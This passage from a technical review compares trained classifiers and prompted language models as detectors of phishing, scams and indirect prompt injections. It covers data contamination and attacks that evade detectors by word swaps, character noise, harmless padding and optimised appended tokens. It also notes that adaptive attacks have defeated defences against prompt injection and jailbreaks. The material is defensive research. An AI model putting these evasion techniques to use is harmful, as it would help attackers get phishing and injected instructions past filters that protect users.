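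Stronger models have come out since these tests, and better procedures can also help. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a multi-agent system that writes a description of how the code should behave, then checks the code against it. The system classified 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs correctly, while the best results they found for untuned models on any public set of pairs were about 22%.

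## General-purpose language models prompted to act as detectors

Prompted models struggled to tell flawed code from its fix, but phishing emails and injected instructions are closer than code to the ordinary writing in their pretraining data. Zero-shot use also removes one cause of failure on unfamiliar data, because the model is not trained for the task on a labelled dataset, so it cannot learn shortcuts from one.

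A prompted model's verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt, because the prompt defines the task. Its pretraining data must cover the languages, scams and kinds of legitimate message it has to handle. The provider may also replace the model with a version that answers the same prompt differently.

### Two open models and a 1% false-alarm budget

Hakim and colleagues ran two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, on the DataPhish emails that had caused so many false alarms for trained classifiers. For gpt-oss-120b, the prompt defined phishing as an attempt to steal credentials, money or personal information, or to get the recipient to open a malicious link or attachment. The model had to give a probability between 0 and 100.

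With its threshold set on old legitimate mail, gpt-oss-120b stayed close to the 1% false-positive budget for all three mail collections. Its FPR was 0.7% with SpamAssassin, 0.8% with CEAS_08 and 1.3% with Ling-Spam, but its recall was only 56.4%, 43.9% and 65.7% respectively. CyberCane's FPR with Ling-Spam was 26.9%. For both detectors, the old mail affects only the threshold, but the threshold still determines how much phishing gets through.

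Llama 3.3 70B ranked emails better. At an actual FPR of 1%, using thresholds chosen with the DataPhish labels, it caught 83.7% of phishing, compared with 73.5% for the best trained classifier and 56.9% for gpt-oss-120b. A fixed cut-off on Llama's probabilities, set without those labels, gave the same recall at an FPR of 0.2%. Recall was probably identical at both rates because Llama output only a few distinct probabilities, which left no useful threshold in between.

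A fixed cut-off worked much less well for gpt-oss-120b, which flagged 6.0% to 8.4% of legitimate mail. Without labelled mail, an operator could not have known which model's probabilities to trust. Labelled mail from the organisation itself also remains useful, because the nearest-neighbour classifier trained on DataPhish caught more phishing than Llama. However, the two models' test sets were not identical.

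### A fine-tuned and a prompted model on a company's data

In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches more directly. They collected 2,742 messages from a Reddit forum about scams, from Google Images and from paid contributors, and labelled each one scam, clean or uncertain. They fine-tuned BERT on 1,200 of these messages and prompted Llama 3.1 70B without examples. A security company then ran both models on 59,991 messages of its own.

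BERT's accuracy fell from 59% on its original test set to 39% on the company's data, while Llama's barely changed, from 61% to 60%. This supports the idea that prompting makes a detector somewhat less dependent on one labelled collection. However, BERT was trained on few examples, with equal numbers of each label, whereas 52% of the company's messages were scams. That difference in proportions may explain part of its drop. Llama's accuracy was stable but modest, since labelling every message a scam would have been 52% accurate on the company's data.

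Zero-shot use does not guarantee even this much, since Bobe and colleagues' smaller models did little better than guessing on Enron before fine-tuning.

### Commercial models when phishing is rare

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial models on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails. Accuracy was 95% for GPT-4o, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 88% for Grok-3. On a second set with 20 phishing and 180 legitimate emails, precision ranged from 34% to 84%, depending on the model and prompt. Some of the recall figures for this set are impossible with 20 phishing emails (97.5% would be 19.5 emails), so only the broad pattern is usable.

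Even an unchanged model would have lower precision on the second set because phishing is rarer there, and using a model zero-shot does not remove that problem.

The same study provides some evidence that pretraining coverage matters. Hasan and colleagues translated a mostly legitimate set of emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rate rose from 2.4% in English to an average of 24.1% in the other languages. GPT-4o's rose from 10.0% to 13.7%, and Grok-3's from 24.1% to 43.3%. The models may have been trained on less ordinary email in these languages, but awkward translation could also have made genuine messages look suspicious.

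Models can also differ in the kind of error they make. Across the 23,100 original and rewritten emails that Toth and colleagues tested, Gemini-3.1-Pro labelled 33 phishing emails as legitimate, compared with 1,190 for Qwen-2.5-72B. But it labelled 398 legitimate emails as phishing, compared with 29 for Qwen. Adding the sender, links and attachment names cut Gemini's false alarms to 215 and the phishing emails Qwen missed to 882.

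This improvement may be larger than it would be on real mail, because a language model generated many of the missing links and file names. It followed rules that gave phishing emails deceptive domains and allowed legitimate emails to use real company domains. *AgentPhishing* (2026) also ran small tests of newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that detection rates on the same emails varied widely between models.

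### The prompt as a hidden threshold

Fomin tested how much a judge's prompt affects its verdicts, using Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and 10,054 test prompts, some with indirect injections and others harmless. The table shows the four versions of the judge's prompt that produced usable answers.

| Judge's prompt | Indirect injections caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
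| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Gives the model the role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the attack in the prompt doubled recall and reduced false alarms, so better wording can improve the model's ability to distinguish attacks from harmless emails. The analyst role raised recall much further, but the model then flagged too many harmless emails for practical use, including 91.1% of those in one dataset. When a fifth prompt called for step-by-step reasoning, the model ran out of space before reaching a verdict on the attacks.

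Each prompt gave only a yes-or-no answer, so an operator could not make small adjustments to the false-alarm rate. Fomin's trained probe has an adjustable threshold, and it caught 68.2% of the injections at a false-alarm rate of 3.4%. That advantage is specific to this small judge and these datasets, and the probe lost accuracy on unseen datasets.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as phishing detectors with ten system prompts on 2,000 synthetic emails. On average, a prompt that stressed security let through 7% of phishing but blocked 57% of legitimate mail. A prompt that stressed efficiency let through 55% of phishing and still blocked 26% of legitimate mail. Models also reacted very differently to the same instruction, so an operator who changes the model has to test the prompt again.

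Tuning a prompt can also bring back the dependence on a dataset that zero-shot use is meant to avoid, even though the model's weights don't change. Litvak improved some prompts by testing them on the benchmark, and one of them relied on a regularity that held for 98% of the benchmark's legitimate emails. With that prompt, GPT-4o-mini blocked 3.8% of the benchmark's legitimate emails and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 1.1%. On 100 legitimate emails without the regularity, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%.

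The effect of extra guidance depends on the model. In Topcuoglu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B with a plain instruction recognised 98.5% of scams but only 1.9% of clean messages. Adding a list of common warning signs lowered the figure for scams to 81.5% but raised the figure for clean messages to 65.4%, a much more useful balance. The same list lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 62.6% for the model that had done best with the plain instruction.

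Labelled examples in the prompt can help too. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (2026) added six examples to prompts for classifying web addresses. The number of phishing addresses that Grok-3-Beta missed fell from 950 to 248, and the number that Claude 3.7 missed fell from 608 to 513. AUROC rose for every model, so the gain did not come only from flagging more addresses. But if the examples come from the same collection as the test data, the result does not measure performance on an unfamiliar source.

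### Speed, cost and confidence

*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) compared three general-purpose models with Jev 1.13, a model that returns a label and a confidence value instead of text. The test set had 740 phishing and 760 legitimate emails.

| | Jev 1.13 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 76.2% | 78.9% | 72.8% |
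| Average response time | 0.58 s | 1.25 s | 1.04 s | 1.31 s |
| Cost per million emails | $15 | $32 | $93 | $102 |
| Average calibration error | 0.159 | 0.183 | 0.162 | 0.218 |

Jev did best on every measure, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence about phishing detection because the origin of the labels is undocumented and the models received only part of each email. They were given the sender, the subject line and a few summary features, such as a count of spelling mistakes, but not the text. Jev's results imply a false positive rate of about 38%, and Gemini's about 39%, so on this evidence neither could safely block mail automatically.

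The speed and cost figures are more useful, although they come from a single run over an ordinary internet connection. The cost reported for Nemotron is puzzling, because the researchers called it through an endpoint labelled free.

A calibration error of 0.16 means that the stated probabilities differed from the actual share of phishing by about 16 points on average. Even perfect calibration on this test set would not carry over to a normal mailbox, where phishing is rarer. If phishing made up 1% of mail instead of 49%, and the phishing and legitimate emails were otherwise the same, only about 4% of the emails given an 80% probability of phishing would be phishing. An operator who uses the probability to decide which emails to block has to correct it for the share of phishing in the mail being filtered.

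Hakim and colleagues measured speed and cost on full email text. Llama 3.3 70B took a median of 4.6 seconds per email and cost about $64 per million emails. CyberCane took 0.20 seconds with a local embedding model, which had no cost per email, and 0.33 seconds with a commercial one, which cost $6.45 per million. A hospital with 10,000 emails a day would pay about 64 cents a day for Llama. Llama would take almost 13 hours to check them one at a time, but the hospital could process several at once.

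Privacy may matter more than price, because using a hosted model means sending the text of each email to its provider. Running a large model locally avoids this but needs expensive hardware. Topcuoglu and colleagues ran their open models, which included Llama 3.1 70B, on two data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

A cheaper detector could screen the mail first and send only suspicious messages to the language model. Hakim and colleagues tried this with CyberCane and gpt-oss-120b, raising an alarm only when both flagged a message. With Ling-Spam as the source of old legitimate mail, the FPR fell from 26.9% to 4.7%, still well over the budget. Depending on the source of old legitimate mail, 14% to 54% of legitimate emails would still have gone to the language model. In most settings, the combination with Llama 3.3 70B as the second stage did not beat Llama alone.

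### Memory or general knowledge

A language model used zero-shot may still have been pretrained on the test data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes that this *data contamination* makes real generalisation hard to distinguish from memorisation. Public email collections are especially exposed because many websites have copied them over the years. The pretraining data may include the emails' labels, but a model can benefit even without them. For example, the Nazario collection contains only phishing, so a model that links a message to that collection can classify it correctly.

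*Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) used 2,500 phishing emails from the Nazario collection and 2,500 legitimate ones from the Enron collection. A model could do well on such data just by recognising which collection each email came from.

Hakim and colleagues' comparison may have a milder form of this problem. They removed DataPhish emails that closely resembled the classifiers' training examples, but Llama's pretraining data could have included other emails from the public collections that DataPhish draws on. Three quarters of the DataPhish emails are rewrites, so exact recall is unlikely to explain all of Llama's lead, though having memorised the originals could still have helped Llama classify some of the rewrites.

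Researchers can rarely check the pretraining data directly, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that statistical tests for whether a model has seen a text often give weak signals on modern models. Researchers therefore need to test the effects of memorisation.

One approach is to remove details that would make an example recognisable. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on tabular data in which performance fell almost to chance after researchers removed or randomised meaningful column names and values. In email, deleting details could also remove evidence of phishing. A fairer test would replace names, companies, dates and wording with plausible alternatives while keeping the request and the relationship between sender and link.

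Rewriting can make an email harder to classify even if the model has never seen it. Private emails can serve as a control for that effect:

memory effect ≈ (public originals − public rewrites) − (private originals − private rewrites)

Each term is a score, such as recall at a fixed false-positive rate. If recall falls from 95% to 88% when researchers rewrite public emails, and from 90% to 87% when they rewrite private ones, the estimated benefit of memory is 7 − 3 = 4 percentage points. The estimate assumes that rewriting would affect the two groups equally without memory.

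Toth and colleagues' data contain 300 private and 3,000 public emails, with six rewrites of each. Qwen-2.5-72B did worse on the private originals than on the public ones, and worse on rewrites than on originals. Both results would be expected if it had memorised public emails. Gemini-3.1-Pro showed neither pattern. But the private emails also differ from the public ones in other ways; for example, some came from companies' phishing-awareness campaigns. Toth and colleagues have since published the private emails, so newer models may have been trained on them too.

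Researchers could also separate memory from drift by testing models with different knowledge cutoffs on phishing from a public collection that spans many years. If memory matters, each model should do worse on emails from after its own cutoff, whereas if the phishing itself became harder, all the models should do worse on emails from the same date onward.

Researchers could run a related test on the recent emails in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, again with matching legitimate mail. They would also have to remove close copies of earlier campaigns, because new emails can reuse old text.

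## Inputs altered on purpose to avoid detection

An adaptive attacker keeps changing a message until it gets past the detector, so the detector can perform worse in use than even a strict test on held-out datasets suggests.

### Average and worst-case error

For a classifier h and a new source of data Q, the average error is

average error = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} ], with (x, y) drawn from Q

Here 1{…} equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and E takes the average. Now let C(x → x′) be the cost of changing x into x′, and let B be the most an attacker can spend. Then

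worst-case error = E[ max 1{h(x′) ≠ y} ], taking the maximum over all x′ with C(x → x′) ≤ B

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses a definition of this kind. In phishing, attackers normally change only the malicious emails, so x′ = x for legitimate ones.

Suppose a simple filter flags any email containing "password" or "verify". On 500 phishing and 500 legitimate emails from a new organisation, it misses 20 phishing emails and flags 10 legitimate ones, an average error of 3%. But 450 of the 480 phishing emails it catches contain only one of the two words, used once. An attacker who can replace one word in each email, such as "password" with "passcode", gets all 450 through. The worst-case error is therefore 48%, and recall falls from 96% to 6%.

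If an attacker can make a phishing email identical to a legitimate one, every classifier must get one of the two wrong. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that, when the classes are equally common, the lowest possible worst-case error is (1 − D)/2. D is the share of phishing emails left unpaired when as many as possible are each paired with a different legitimate email that the attacker could make them match. If at most 30 of 100 phishing emails can be paired this way with 100 legitimate ones, D is 0.7 and no classifier can have a worst-case error below 15%.

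### The price of evading a website classifier

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily phishing websites could get past a classifier. It used a public collection of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features with values of −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or 1 (legitimate). Logistic regression and three classifiers built from decision trees were 92.7% to 96.5% accurate, with AUROCs of at least 0.979.

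The researchers then gave each step (from −1 to 0 or from 0 to 1) an effort score based on how long the change would take.

| Kind of feature | Examples | Cost per step | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Security certificate, destinations of links | 1 | Hours to days |
| Registration and indexing | Length of domain registration, listing in Google | 3 | Days to weeks |
| Infrastructure | Age of the domain, visitor traffic | 4 | Weeks to months |

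Their two main measures are the minimal evasion cost (MEC) and the survival rate S(B):

MEC(x) = min C(x → x′), over all x′ that the classifier labels legitimate

S(B) = P(MEC(x) > B), among phishing sites that the classifier originally detects

A search finds the exact MEC by first trying the combinations of changes that use the least budget. If the lowest-budget way to disguise a site is to change its certificate value from −1 to 1, its MEC is 2, so the classifier still detects it at a budget of 1 but not at 2.

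The median MEC was 2 for all four classifiers. Of the sites they had originally detected, the classifiers still detected only 22% to 28% at a budget of 2 and 2% to 3% at a budget of 4. Three features accounted for 82% to 96% of the changes. In this search, the attacker can query the classifier without limit, but a simpler search with only 50 queries raised the share still detected at a budget of 2 by at most 8 percentage points.

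#### Does the limit apply to every classifier?

Allagan and colleagues argue that choosing a different classifier cannot solve this problem. They assume that the features and costs are fixed, and that a share α of detected sites can evade the classifier through one change at the lowest available cost, c_min. The MEC of those sites is then at most c_min, and if α is at least one half, so is the median MEC. They conclude that only different features or higher costs can raise the MEC of those sites.

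The proof is correct, but its conclusion is close to its premise. The share α depends on the classifier as well as the features. A new certificate could not fool a classifier that ignored certificates, although that classifier might be less accurate. The argument therefore covers only classifiers whose α has been measured or can be shown to be large. A limit on all classifiers would require the condition in Bhagoji and colleagues' theorem, that attackers can give phishing sites the same feature values as legitimate ones.

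The argument also does not explain why the median was 2. Only 31% of detected sites could evade detection at a cost of 1, which is too few to determine the median. The coarse cost scale may be part of the reason, since moving one surface feature from −1 to 1 costs 2.

The choice of classifier did matter in one experiment, where the researchers kept only eight features, mostly about infrastructure, and ruled out changes that made infrastructure features look fully legitimate. At the largest budget tested, 18, the three tree-based classifiers still detected 17% to 19% of the sites, while every site could evade logistic regression. Using only eight features lowered the best classifier's accuracy from 96.5% to 90.4%.

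#### From website features to text

These costs do not carry over directly to email. Text has no agreed list of features with a cost for changing each one, and replacing a word takes almost no effort. The main constraint is that the message must still persuade its reader. The same edit can also affect classifiers differently. Replacing "verify" with "confirm" may defeat a word list but barely change an embedding, so pretraining could make evasion harder. Researchers would have to measure α separately for each text classifier.

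A phishing email can copy a genuine notice word for word and change only the address behind the link. A classifier that receives only the visible text must then give both messages the same label.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger pretrained models are harder to evade. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters to detect spam, and all were at least 98% accurate on ordinary emails. The attack used the model's internals to choose ten tokens to add to the end of each email. It succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On film reviews, by contrast, its success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to below 20% for the largest.

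Adversarial training helped more reliably. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model and added the altered texts, with their correct labels, to its training data. After five rounds, attack success rates on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%. But no model reliably kept this protection when the added text came at the start of an email instead of the end. If attackers and defenders both doubled their computing power, attackers gained the advantage at every model size tested, although the advantage shrank as models grew.

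Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Howe and colleagues note that even leading models remained vulnerable despite concerted efforts to protect them.

### Random noise and chosen changes

*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* tested DistilBERT on emails with characters randomly deleted, inserted or replaced, sometimes with similar-looking ones, as in "acc0unt". The table gives accuracy for four ways of training the model.

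| Training | No noise | 5% of characters | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.2% | 54.5% |
| With altered embeddings | 98.0% | 95.8% | 87.8% | 60.5% |
| With character noise | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| With both | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

Pretraining offered little protection against heavy noise. About 61% of the emails were legitimate, so labelling every email legitimate would have been more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning at the highest noise level. One reason is that few words stay intact, so the model has to work from unfamiliar fragments. If each character has a 20% chance of changing, the word "password" has a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of staying intact.

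The second row uses the fast gradient method, which moves each email's embeddings slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient, which gives that direction, and ε is the step size, set to 0.01. The model trains on both the original and the shifted embeddings. This helped much less than training on noisy text, probably because a small shift in the embeddings doesn't imitate a misspelled word well.

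The study also reports a cross-domain test on the CEAS_08 collection. At 20% noise, accuracy was 67.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 95.7% with both defences. But the study divided CEAS_08 into its own training, validation and test sets and apparently retrained the models on it. The result therefore shows that the defences work on a second collection, but not that robustness learned on one collection transfers to another.

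All these figures are average errors on a new distribution of noisy text, and the training noise was a milder form of the test noise. An attacker would choose which characters to change, and might need to change only a few. Heavy noise would be a poor choice because recipients would notice it.

*Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* tested models on 275 emails that other researchers had altered with attack software. Accuracy fell from about 99% to 64% for both DistilBERT and logistic regression on word counts, so pretraining gave no measurable advantage. Most of the errors were false alarms. DistilBERT caught 91% of the phishing emails but flagged 76% of the legitimate ones, while logistic regression caught 87% and flagged 70%. The altered emails came from a different source from the training data, and the study did not test their unaltered versions. Unfamiliar legitimate mail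 may therefore have caused much of the drop, as it did in the CyberCane experiments.

Prompted general-purpose models did better in a small test by Hasan and colleagues, who altered 189 phishing emails. The altered versions got past GPT-4o in 4.2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 12.7% and Grok-3 in none. But Grok-3 had by far the highest false-positive rate of the three on the researchers' English emails, so its perfect result may partly come from flagging emails too readily.

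### Padding with harmless text

An attacker can also leave the phishing text alone and add harmless text around it. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* described this as one of the most common ways to get spam past a filter. The attack works when harmless words can offset suspicious ones, or when a classifier averages over the whole message.

CyberCane's standard version has the second weakness. Its segment version instead uses the highest score of the whole email and its parts:

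n_seg(x) = max{ n(x), n(x₁), …, n(x_m) }

Suppose a phishing email scores 0.80 and the threshold is 0.60. After the attacker adds an equal amount of ordinary office mail, the whole email might score only 0.55 and get through. If the classifier scores the two parts separately, the phishing part still gets 0.80 and the office mail perhaps 0.30, so the highest score remains 0.80.

Hakim and colleagues padded every phishing email in their DataPhish test set with an equal length of legitimate text and left the thresholds unchanged. The table gives recall.

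| Source of old legitimate mail | Whole email, unpadded | Whole email, padded | By segment, unpadded | By segment, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 86.4% | 51.7% | 82.0% | 71.7% |
| CEAS_08 | 78.4% | 24.9% | 77.1% | 64.1% |
| Ling-Spam | 94.7% | 85.4% | 88.9% | 83.6% |

Segment scoring prevented most of the loss, and doubling the padding made little further difference. Some loss remained, probably because a segment can contain the end of the phishing text and the start of the padding. With Ling-Spam, whole-email scoring still caught slightly more padded phishing, but its threshold also produced far more false alarms. The padding was not designed to defeat segment scoring. An attacker could mix harmless sentences into the phishing text itself, and adaptive attacks of this kind were not tested.

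The idea is older than language models. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, divided emails into parts and classified an email as spam if any part was spam. If the parts are fixed, adding another cannot lower the maximum:

max(s₁, …, s_m, s_new) ≥ max(s₁, …, s_m)

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) apply this principle to malware detectors in *More Is Never Less*. None of the attacks they tested got past these detectors by adding harmless features, even when the attacker knew the design. But detectors with this guarantee often perform considerably worse on unaltered files, because harmless features can no longer count as evidence that a file is safe.

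The guarantee also depends on what the detector measures. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that adding content can easily reduce a proportion, such as the share of a file made up of one byte value. Similarly, padding an email can reduce the share of the text that requests a password, but not the number of requests. Neither measure protects against an attacker who rewrites the request.

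Taking the maximum can also cause false alarms on long documents, as it did for the prompt-injection detector DeFuse, so an operator has to set the threshold using documents of realistic length.

### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence that attackers can evade can still be useful if evading it costs more than the attack is worth. Suppose a mass phishing campaign is likely to earn $2,000. Its sender could spend an hour rewording the messages, but would probably lose money by paying $3,000 for an established domain. A fraudster hoping to divert a single payment of $200,000 could do both and still profit. Higher costs therefore deter mass campaigns more than targeted fraud.

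Sender authentication makes it harder to use someone else's domain. It has three main parts: SPF lists the servers allowed to send mail for a domain, DKIM adds a digital signature to each message, and DMARC publishes what the domain's owner wants done with mail that fails these checks. Rewording an email does not change the results. However, Hakim and colleagues assume that attackers can register a similar-looking domain or take over a real one. Mail from either can pass because authentication confirms which domain sent a message, not whether the sender is honest.

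Poorly designed checks can also block legitimate mail. Hakim and colleagues looked up the current domain records for 180 legitimate and 140 phishing emails. A check that read the records strictly flagged 37 legitimate emails, many of them from subdomains that rely on their parent organisation's records. A check that followed the email standards more closely flagged only 13 legitimate emails and still flagged all 140 phishing emails. That last result is weak evidence that the check detects phishing, though, because the emails are old and some of the phishing domains may have disappeared since.

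Evading detection can also take time. Allagan and colleagues cite earlier research in which the median phishing campaign lasted less than 21 hours, so few attackers would wait weeks for a new domain to gain a history. A hijacked domain already has a history, so domain age is a less reliable signal than the cost table suggests.

Other features are hard to change because the attack depends on them. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) calls these features conserved because an attacker cannot change one by itself without breaking the malicious function. Including them made detectors of malicious PDF files significantly more robust. In a phishing email, the equivalent might be a link that has to lead to a page the attacker controls.

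In *PhishSigma++*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an email detector around such relations. In one of their examples, an attacker poses as the company HarborView and displays a HarborView web address, but the sender's domain and the link's real destination are unrelated to the company. The attacker can rewrite every sentence of the email without removing that mismatch. The detector compares 40 types of item, including sender domains, link addresses, brand names and urgent phrases, and learns which relations between them indicate an attack.

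When harmless text made up 80% of each malicious email's body, the F1 of PhishSigma++ fell only from 0.968 to 0.958. The word-based filter SpamBayes fell from 0.967 to 0.024, and a ready-made DistilBERT detector fell from 0.937 to 0.728. The comparison favours PhishSigma++ because the researchers refitted it on padded emails but did not retrain DistilBERT. They also did not test attacks on the relations PhishSigma++ uses, such as choosing a domain that contains the brand's name.

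PhishSigma++'s ordinary accuracy may also be inflated. It was about 99% accurate or better on three collections that each supplied only malicious or only legitimate emails. On SpamAssassin, the one collection that supplied both, it caught 73% of the spam and passed 89% of the legitimate mail. Spam differs from phishing, which may explain part of the gap, but the detector may also have learned to recognise the collections from their headers.

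A fraudster who takes over an employee's account can send a colleague a payment request that passes every authentication check and contains no link. Hakim and colleagues exclude such emails from the attacks CyberCane is meant to detect.
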